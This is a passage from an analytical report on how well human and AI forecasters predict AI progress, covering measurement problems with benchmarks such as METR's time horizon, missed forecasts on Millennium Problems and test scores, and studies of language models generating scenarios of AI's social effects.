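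The units used in a question could affect how well a model forecasts. The time horizon curves upwards when measured in hours, but its logarithm and the combined capability scale have both risen roughly in a straight line. The stronger models did better on straight-line series, even when a sudden fall followed. Asking a model how many more times the horizon will double might therefore be safer than asking for a number of hours, although nobody has tested this on AI trends.

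Recent surprises have mostly been in the direction of faster progress. The slope of the combined scale rose in 2024, and METR's early estimate of the doubling time was much too long for 2025. A forecaster who raised the high end of their range would have done better in those years. Language models don't always extrapolate AI trends, either. All six that Wu and colleagues tested predicted a sharp slowdown in progress on Humanity's Last Exam.

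A language model could in principle improve on the trend line by reading about causes, such as planned data centres or a new training method, and adjusting the slope in advance. This is difficult to test on past data. Current models' training data covers the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, so a backtest that asked one to forecast progress as of September 2024 would be contaminated by information from after that date.

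### Measures that do not line up

Human and AI forecasters have to work with the same public measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Costa then audited the record, covering 62 systems up to 12 August 2026.

Forecasting how a slowdown in computing power would affect AI progress requires figures for both computing power and capability. A language model can search for published figures faster than a person, but it cannot recover unpublished ones. Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Developers had mostly kept the training figures for closed systems private, including those for every closed system from 2026. All 35 open-weight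 systems had a training estimate, but none had a time horizon.

New versions of a test can change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its original task suite and the larger one from January 2026. When a time horizon doubled on the original suite, it grew about 2.3 times on the new one. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed how it measured existing models. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison includes only seven systems. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would require about 31 systems.

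The record also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). This is partly because Costa chose to look for time horizons, and the 52 results seem to be 26 systems, each counted at two success rates. Still, the results share the same tasks and methods, so a flaw in either could affect the whole trend.

METR's own tasks had also become too easy for the best systems by May 2026, when METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite contains much longer tasks and some that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI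 systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Even a good forecast of the time horizon could therefore mispredict how much work AI will do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found signs of acceleration. But METR has also found that AI systems do worse on messy tasks than on tasks a program can grade.

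Costa recommends that a dated forecast name the exact version of the test, the scaffold, the computing budget, and the rule for linking old results to new ones.

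## Asking AI forecasters how fast AI will advance

An AI forecaster that can match the best people on elections and oil prices may still forecast AI progress poorly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to ask one which strategies would do most to reduce existential risk. In November 2026 he described what experts at FRI had told him, most of it discouraging. By his account, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though their methods work well on nearly every other subject.

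His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had a recognised solution at the time. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved another.

### The 5% forecast

Alexander credits the 5% to human and AI forecasters together and names none of them, so we can learn little from it about AI forecasters. The comparable forecasts with known authors came from people. FRI's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On Metaculus, 17 people had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) by June 2026, and their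 median date was December 2035.

FRI had also put a version of the question to the more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asking how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median probability for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

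Three results from late 2026 bear on these forecasts. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The paper included a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the code solves the problem and that the paper contains something different.

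On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the proof and the statement it proves the next day. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 25 November that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed the statement, but Understanding AI also describes an outside check. For the third result, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the company's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The other half of that problem is still open, according to *AI has proved that a theory underpinning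 fundamental physics is trustworthy* (Mint).

AI has therefore very probably solved at least one Millennium Problem, or helped a person solve one. Clay has not recognised any of the solutions. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so no proof from 2026 can qualify before late 2028. If "solve" meant a solution recognised by Clay, the chance for 2026 was practically zero and 5% was too high.

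LEAP's question does depend on Clay's decision. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. That forecast will probably score well even though the proofs came far earlier than most people expected. He gave 40% for 2030, which could be too high. Clay took seven years after publication to recognise the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay would put the next award in 2033.

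### How people have done

These rules make the Millennium Problems a poor test, but forecasters have missed clearer targets too. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The squared errors were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

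In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. When he joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most of the other participants expected a lower score. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies' combined figure was $100 billion by July.

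Todd found some forecasts that were right or too fast. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated the leading company's revenue, but events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

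The date of Todd's review, October 2026, favours his conclusion. A forecast for December can already be shown to be too low if it has been exceeded, but it can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd does acknowledge that one of his own forecasts, that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, may prove too high.

A survey about 2025 avoids this problem because nobody scored it until the year was over. The AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and Epoch AI reviewed their answers. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

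| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
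| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The main test on which forecasts were too high was SWE-bench Verified, where the score fell seven points short of the median forecast. Some respondents had reasonably argued that companies tune their models for this test and that scores rise quickly once they start climbing.

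The same people did less well at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to each.

Forecasts of AI performance on FrontierMath have depended heavily on who made them. Early in 2025, the AI Digest's respondents forecast a score of 40% for the end of that year and were right. Later in 2025, most members of LEAP forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026. They had more recent information and were forecasting for a date a year later, yet they expected a lower score. The two surveys may have given people different starting figures, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

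### How AI forecasters have done

AI forecasters have a much shorter public record on AI than people do. They came close to the best people only in 2026, so Alexander's "every year" can apply only to people and weaker models. The tournament results do not separate questions about AI from the rest. In one scored case, the sealed CUSP question on OSWorld-Verified, all six models predicted too late a date, but one question is not enough to establish a bias.

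In July 2026, Alexander published forecasts by two leading systems on Astral Codex Ten. He asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres' activity. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander did not set a deadline, so nobody can score the answers as published. The question is also as much about diplomacy as about AI.

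Even with a deadline, one outcome would hardly help a tester distinguish a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 10%. If there were no treaty by then, their squared errors would be 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent scores. The tester would need many similar questions. Out of 50 independent unlikely events, a forecaster who gives each a 2% chance expects one to happen, while a forecaster who gives each a 10% chance expects five.

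Alexander did not accept the low numbers. He wrote that such a treaty was probably outside the range of events these systems had proved they could forecast, and that AI experts had forecast AI better than superforecasters before. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject AI forecasters the first time they challenged his views. His argument is a fair reason to distrust the forecasts, but not to think the true probability is higher, since a forecaster who underestimates technical progress may still be right about what two governments will agree to.

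### Why the forecasts might be too low

Some forecasters, including people as well as models without search, may start from old information. Last year's figure is a poor starting point in a field where revenue or test scores can double in a year. The $4.7 billion starting figure in the AI Digest survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the combined total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times. The same growth from the later figure would have given about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between forecast and result. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8 times.

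Newer figures might not correct AI forecasters' predictions either. The CUSP models had up-to-date records and still forecast a sharp slowdown on Humanity's Last Exam, so old information can't be the only reason a model predicts slow progress.

Another explanation is that forecasters rely on base rates, which work well for almost all other questions. Mayland notes that the Millennium Problems are on average about 100 years old and that mathematicians have solved one of the seven. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, or about a 0.9% chance each year that one of the other six will be solved. Counting only the 26 years since Clay announced its prizes gives about 4% a year. Someone who started from either rate and adjusted it a little for recent progress could easily have arrived at 5%, though this does not prove that the unnamed forecasters reasoned this way.

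Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was well above the base rate. The biggest influence on it was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, and he suspects some of the other panellists had never seen the statement.

A base rate is only as reliable as the past cases used to calculate it, and different sets of cases can support opposite forecasts. In early 2025, a forecaster could use the slower trend in AI capabilities from before 2024 or the faster one since. Todd often chose a figure halfway between them, but the faster trend continued. He also mistakenly projected gains in percentage points instead of proportions. After a score doubled from 2% to 4%, he tended to expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, though another doubling would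 take it to 20%. In the AI Digest survey, some of the people who underestimated scores on Cybench had not extrapolated the trend at all, and reasoned only that the test was hard.

Alexander suggests that reasoning from a big idea, usually a poor forecasting strategy, may work better for AI. One such idea is scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. But people with big ideas about AI have also been badly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk predicted AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Problem that year. A strategy can look good in hindsight if people remember only those who used it and were right.

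AI forecasters might also be repeating human mistakes. They read human forecasts while researching a question, and FRI had already found that GPT-4.5 almost copied the market prices in its prompts. Surveys, expert panels and years of sceptical commentary in the training text give them many human views about AI to copy. Researchers could test this directly by running the same system with and without access to human forecasts. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the OSWorld-Verified forecasts, because few people are likely to have published a date for reaching an exact score on a specialised test.

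#### One mistake or many?

Some of the experts who spoke to Alexander doubt that there is anything to explain. Even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and because AI results are correlated, one cause can produce many surprises. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance. If the milestones are independent, at least eight will happen about once in 2.7 million cases. If all ten depend on a single breakthrough with a 10% chance, they will all happen one time in ten. A long list of missed forecasts, such as Todd's, may therefore be much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

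This excuse weakens as the years pass, because forecasters who make new forecasts each year can learn from their mistakes. If they learn well, their next median forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, and it would be too low four years in a row one time in 16. That is unusual but not very surprising. Some of the forecasts that failed in 2025 were also made in 2022, so the forecasters had no chance to learn from the years between.

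If the misses were one piece of bad luck, forecasters can expect to be about right on average from now on. They should not expect a run of overestimates to offset the earlier misses. Progress might slow abruptly, for example if investment fell, but the past errors would not cause the slowdown.

The errors also differ by subject. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in that earlier tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst saw no obvious common cause behind the largest misses, and noted that overestimates tended to be large. In the AI Digest survey, respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern.

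Superforecasters do not always predict the slowest progress. In February 2026, FRI published LEAP forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. That July, FRI announced that AI had probably reached parity, so all three forecasts look too late, although matching the score is easier than beating it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many respondents expected an early win because FRI tests so many systems against the fixed human score that one may pass it by luck. These respondents forecast an earlier date because they knew the test well, and many of them did not think that winning it would mean much.

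### Telling a model to expect faster progress

If AI forecasters are too cautious about AI, a user could try to correct them in the prompt. Alexander asked FRI's experts about telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They said this doesn't work, because the model gives higher estimates on every question related to AI without really working out what the view implies.

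A forecaster who believed AI would advance rapidly would raise some probabilities and lower others. If AI will soon do most programming, high scores on coding tests become more likely, but software companies become less likely to hire many junior programmers. The effect on the chance of a treaty is unclear, since rapid progress would give governments more reason to negotiate but less time to do it. A model that raises all three probabilities is probably not working out the effect on each one separately.

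In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven median forecasts in the table were too low. A small uniform increase would have improved those five and made the other two worse. An increase large enough to correct the Cybench forecast, which was 20 points too low, would have made the almost perfect FrontierMath forecast much less accurate.

Even a model that imitated the view well might not forecast better. The survey respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The survey covered only one year, and the two groups might differ more over five. Alexander reports the opinion of FRI's experts without any figures, so it may apply only to particular models and prompts.

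### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast offers a more careful way to separate the pace of AI from its consequences. The user asks what would follow if progress were fast, and supplies their own probability that it will be. For two possibilities, fast (F) and slow (S), the probability of an outcome A is

P(A) = P(A | F) × P(F) + P(A | S) × P(S)

where P(A | F) is the probability of A if progress is fast. Suppose a model thinks that a safety policy has a 30% chance of being adopted if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. If the model gives fast progress a 10% chance, adoption has a probability of 7.5%. A user who thinks the chance of fast progress is 50% can keep the model's conditional answers and get 17.5%. The formula also gives a cheap check, because a model that gives these answers and then puts adoption at 20% has contradicted itself.

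This works only if the conditional answers are good. When FRI tested AI systems about a year before Alexander's post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional questions. The experts expect gradual improvement as models become more capable. They would not guess whether current systems are better than the average smart person, but thought these systems were still worse than top superforecasters. FRI was preparing a new test that would take a few months.

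A model that is wrong about how fast AI will advance may also be wrong about the effects of fast progress. For instance, it might predict slow progress because it underestimates how useful AI systems are to researchers. Asking it to assume fast progress will not correct that underestimate, so its conditional forecasts would contain the same mistake.

Advice about policy needs more than a good conditional forecast, because an event and its consequences can have a common cause. Alexander's example is an election. If the opposition wins during a recession, the economy may be weak afterwards even if the new government improves it. A safety law for AI could look harmful for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year. Lawmakers have a 60% chance of passing the law if the accident happens and 10% if it does not. The chance of another accident in the following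 year is:

| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 30% | 40% |
| After no accident | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. But 60% of the cases with the law follow a year with an accident, compared with 10% of the cases without it, so the overall chance of a later accident is 20% with the law and 13% without it. A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster would therefore give a higher risk if the law passes, and a reader could easily take this as an argument against a law that works.

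Asking about each row separately solves the problem in this example. FRI's experts told Alexander that a causal forecast basically combines conditional forecasts to account for enough background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No one would ask a team of people for that many forecasts, but an AI forecaster can make them at a modest cost. At least one company already does something like this, although no study has measured how well it works.

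Choosing the right conditions is a bigger difficulty than the number of combinations. Leaving out an important common cause can reverse the answer, as in the example. Adding a condition that the policy itself affects is also a mistake. If the law works by increasing safety spending, and the forecaster holds that spending constant, the law will appear to do nothing. Each of the 1,024 forecasts also has its own error, which may be larger than the effect the user wants to measure.

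Users could instead tell the model that they want the causal effect, even though nobody can score the answer. Alexander had suggested this in July, since an AI forecaster, unlike a trader, can't profit from an awkwardly worded question. The experts at FRI were not enthusiastic. Their experiments with saved Freeciv games could be used to check causal forecasts against real differences in outcome. The experiments could show whether models can tell the three kinds of question apart, but not whether the models understand AI policy.

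### Forecasts many years ahead

Most decisions about AI depend on what will happen over several years, but the evidence on AI forecasters covers only a few months. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Alexander knows of one encouraging study, which looked at forecasts over 25 years, but it tested only people.

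*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across all its questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If an AI forecaster persuaded every expert to adopt the same forecast, it would remove the disagreement but would not necessarily make them more accurate. If it shared their tendency to expect slow progress, it would remove the few forecasts that were closest to the truth.

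Alexander thinks the ideal test would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1990 could forecast the following 25 years, and researchers could score its answers the same day. They would have to keep all later text out of its training, including modern notes and introductions to old books. There is also less old text to train on, so a bad result might mean only that the model was weak. The questions could also give away answers, since asking about the internet would suggest that it became important.

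## Scenarios of AI's effects written by language models

Many questions about AI's future are too broad to forecast because they have no specific outcome to score. Examples include how AI companions will affect friendship and how a law on AI-generated news would change politics. People have therefore also asked language models for stories and lists of possible consequences.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Spaniol and Rowland pointed out in *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023) that such tools could write scenarios on almost any topic at practically no cost. They asked whether the output met the usual definitions of a scenario, and concluded that it was useful mainly as raw material for people to develop. Researchers have since tried to measure how good that material is.

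### Stories with and without a law

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write stories about the harms of AI in the media, then rewrite them as if Article 50 of the EU AI Act were in force. Article 50 sets transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. People then rated both versions.

The harms came from a list of 50 that earlier researchers had drawn up from stories written by people. They fall into ten themes, such as politics and well-being. When a prompt named only the theme, GPT-4 kept writing about the same few harms. Nine of its ten stories about well-being described mental harm, and none described physical harm. The researchers therefore named each harm in turn and asked for three short stories about it, set in the United States in 2029. A second prompt gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite the story accordingly.

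Two of the researchers checked whether each story showed the intended harm and dropped 11 harms for which GPT-4 kept writing about something else. One was discrimination, possibly because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid offensive text.

This left 117 pairs of stories for 234 raters in the United States. Six people read each pair, half of them starting with the rewritten version. They answered four questions about each story on a scale from 1 to 5:

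- Severity: how bad is what happens?
- Plausibility: is it reasonable to think this may happen?
- Magnitude: how many people could the harm affect?
- Vulnerable groups: how specific is the risk to people at greater risk of poor physical and social health?

The rewritten stories seemed less harmful. Average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.28, magnitude from 3.79 to 3.56, and specificity to vulnerable groups from 3.06 to 2.93. Plausibility hardly moved, from 3.94 to 3.91. The researchers call even that change statistically significant, but given the spread they report, it could easily be chance. The change in severity differed by theme:

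| Theme | Pairs of stories | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3 | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | 6 | −0.72 |
| Labour | 15 | −0.63 |
| Politics | 12 | −0.56 |
| Well-being | 6 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | 15 | −0.36 |
| Media quality | 36 | −0.34 |
| Education | 6 | not significant |
| Security | 6 | not significant |
| Social cohesion | 12 | not significant |

The researchers conclude that people see the law as largely ineffective in the last few areas. But the study had six pairs each on education and security, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The largest effect, on copyright, is based on only three pairs.

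These ratings measure how readers perceive two stories, not whether the law works, because GPT-4 decided what the law would do. In one story, a reader named Mary feels trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, labels on AI-written articles prompt her to look for opposing arguments by human authors, and the average severity rating falls by two points. In another story, a fabricated scandal drives a candidate out of a race, but once the article carries a label, all its readers pay attention to the fact-check. Real readers may ignore labels and publishers may leave them off, and if GPT-4 had written the story that way, the same law would have looked ineffective.

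The study also had no control rewrite. A model asked to rewrite a grim story in light of a new law may make it less grim whatever the law says. Researchers could test this by giving the model an irrelevant law, such as one on parking, and checking whether severity still falls. Raters also knew that the second story was a new version of the first, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

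Barnett and colleagues recommend the method for brainstorming and for deciding which effects deserve a proper trial. These uses seem reasonable because a poor choice at this stage does little harm. In the trial itself, researchers would have to show labelled and unlabelled articles to real readers.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may be able to depict the harms it could not. The study also had no human-written stories to compare with GPT-4's, which using a newer model would not fix.

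### Simulated participants

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's ideas with people's in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They used an exercise called the Futures Wheel, in which participants write a new technology in the centre of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same about each answer. Three rounds usually produce enough chains of consequences to serve as outlines for scenarios. In one chain, families start talking to avatars of dead relatives, then sue one another over misuse of the avatars, and eventually overload the courts.

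The study covered four technologies at different stages of development:

- a chatbot companion for lonely people, already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, in early release
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, in small trials
- an app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers, which exists only as a concept

The simulated participants were six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave each copy a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks. The copies did not see one another's answers. In the last round, the researchers asked the copies for systemic consequences, meaning ones that spread widely through society or international markets. Each copy then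 sorted its answers into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

The researchers ran the whole process 30 times for each technology. An average run on the griefbot produced 110 consequences, including 58 risks, of which 47 were distinct. In a test of repeated runs, few new ideas appeared after about the twentieth.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople worked through the exercise individually. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask an AI model for suggestions.

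#### Number and range

The lists for the raters contained 25 to 32 risks per technology from the simulated participants. Without AI help, experts produced 7 to 30 and laypeople 14 to 20. With AI help, the two groups produced 13 to 33.

The researchers sorted the risks into political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal ones. For all four technologies, the simulated participants' risks were spread more evenly over these categories than the unaided experts' risks, and for three they were also spread more evenly than the unaided laypeople's. Between 42% and 78% of the simulated participants' risks were still social, and none concerned the environment. Even with duplicates removed, seven of the 31 risks in the published griefbot list are about mental-health services.

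#### Quality

A group of 170 experts rated the risks named by the simulated participants, and another 120 rated those named by the people. Neither group knew where the risks came from. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the simulated participants first, then the figure for people without AI help. All rows except the first use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experts' rating | AI toy | Griefbot | Assisted-dying app |
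|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Plausibility | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| Specific to this technology | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |
| Novelty | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Originality | 3.20 / 3.35 | 3.26 / 2.71 | 3.21 / 3.03 |
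| Usefulness | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |
| Need to learn more to use it | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

These figures don't support Fröhling and colleagues' description of the people's risks as neither novel nor original. The two sets were rated nearly equal in novelty, and the simulated participants' risks were clearly more original only for the griefbot. Their risks were rated less plausible for the other two technologies, and experts thought they would have to learn considerably more to make use of them. Different experts rated the two sets, so small differences may come from the raters.

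The simulated participants' clearest advantage was in systemic risks, probably in part because the prompt defined a systemic consequence and asked for one. Grand wording may also have helped. For example, one griefbot entry, "Global AI technology adoption is severely hindered", describes an enormous effect without explaining how griefbots would cause it. People tended to write about smaller effects, such as users becoming lonelier or children falling behind at school.

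Seven specialists also discussed the lists in interviews. The researchers call them domain leaders, although four were doctoral students. They found the lists broad and liked not having to start from a blank page, but judged only about 75% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic. One specialist dismissed data breaches because they can happen with any AI product. Another doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. Two specialists disagreed about the assisted-dying app, with one judging 58% of the risks systemic and the other 92%.

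The specialists added 19 risks. For example, a child might tell only an AI toy about abuse, so that no adult hears of it. Griefbots might take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities. Mass-producing AI toys would create electronic waste, an environmental risk the simulated participants had missed. Many of the additions depend on knowing how a family, school or hospital works. The simulated participants could have had this knowledge too, since much of it is in books, but the prompts included no request for it.

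A stronger model might also have done better. In a pilot, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers chose the smaller model because GPT-5 cost roughly 75 times as much per run. They did not have experts rate GPT-5's ideas.

### Scenarios in workshops

A scenario that experts would rate poorly may still start a useful discussion. Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Time Machine* with a tool that sends GPT-4 a hypothesis about the future and up to four trends, which users pick from a deck of 80 cards. GPT-4 returns a story and the main challenges it raises. In six workshops of about three hours each, 222 people produced 198 scenarios. They answered yes or no to whether each scenario generated debate and whether it contributed new ideas.

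| Trial | Subject | Scenarios | Generated debate | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health and education services | 32 | 47% | 52% |
| 2 | Governance of resources | 42 | 94% | 71% |
| 3 | Inequality | 26 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | Challenges of the health system | 35 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | Digital health services for the elderly | 52 | 77% | 69% |
| 6 | Preventing bad outcomes in health care | 11 | 82% | 100% |

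The researchers report that, with suitable prompts, more than 70% of the scenarios led to discussion and more than half contained new ideas. They improved the prompt after each of the first two trials. The topics also changed, as did the participants, who were academics in the first trial and environmentalists and politicians in the second, so the prompt may not explain the better results. The share of scenarios with new ideas doubled from the third trial to the sixth, even though the prompt stayed the same.

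By the last trial, participants had begun typing in a specific policy, product or service and asking what would follow from it. The researchers think this produced more practical stories, though the trial had only 11 stories.

No group discussed a human-written scenario, and none discussed only its hypothesis. The groups had just agreed on a hypothesis and four trends, so they probably had plenty to talk about without a scenario. A scenario can also start a debate because it is obviously wrong. A better test would randomly assign each group a scenario by GPT-4, a scenario by a person or no scenario, then have outsiders judge the resulting ideas without knowing which group they came from.

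Participants found some of the stories too optimistic about technology. The researchers added settings for location and optimism, with mixed results. GPT-4 also tended to write about the distant future, while many participants wanted to look no more than five or ten years ahead. The trials mostly concerned public services, so they are only indirect evidence about scenarios of AI's own development.

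### The OECD's seven prompts

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, an undated guide, gives a procedure that anyone with a chatbot can follow. Two OECD staff members devised it because they needed scenarios for strategy meetings and had minutes instead of weeks to prepare them. They had already spent about half of their time describing the situation. They separated their own organisation from the people and bodies it deals with (the transactional environment) and from outside forces such as elections (the contextual environment). The separation matters because the scenarios are meant to test how an organisation would act under conditions it did not choose.

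A public broadcaster planning its use of AI, for example, could follow the seven prompts like this:

1. Describe the organisation and its two environments. The broadcaster might list its regulator, its journalists' union and the companies that sell it AI tools, followed by outside forces such as the price of AI and the next election.
2. Ask for the organisation's most important objectives, to check that the model has understood the description.
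3. Ask which changes in the transactional environment could disrupt those objectives. A supplier might withdraw the model that the newsroom relies on.
4. Ask for the most surprising and important changes in the contextual environment. The public might come to trust AI presenters more than human ones.
5. Ask the model to combine these changes into four contrasting stories and give each a catchy name.
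6. Ask for two questions per story that the organisation should consider now.
7. Ask for a table of the four stories, with the main changes, opportunities, threats and effects on the organisation's work.

The user corrects each answer before going on to the next prompt, and can add forecasts or early signs of change at the third and fourth prompts. These two steps largely determine the range of the scenarios. All four stories draw on the same lists of changes, so a development that neither the model nor the user lists will probably be missing from all of them.

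The guide is for people who already know how to build scenarios, and it warns that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". It calls the technique experimental and says the results can be strange, unpleasant or useless. The results may be good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but they would need a thorough review before official publication. The guide also advises users to check for prejudice and invented facts, protect confidential information and disclose that they used AI.

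The OECD guide reports no test of the scenarios' quality. Its statement that these tools don't conduct research is out of date, since current models can search the web. They could gather evidence of change before the third prompt, although the user would still have to check it.

### Ways to evaluate a scenario

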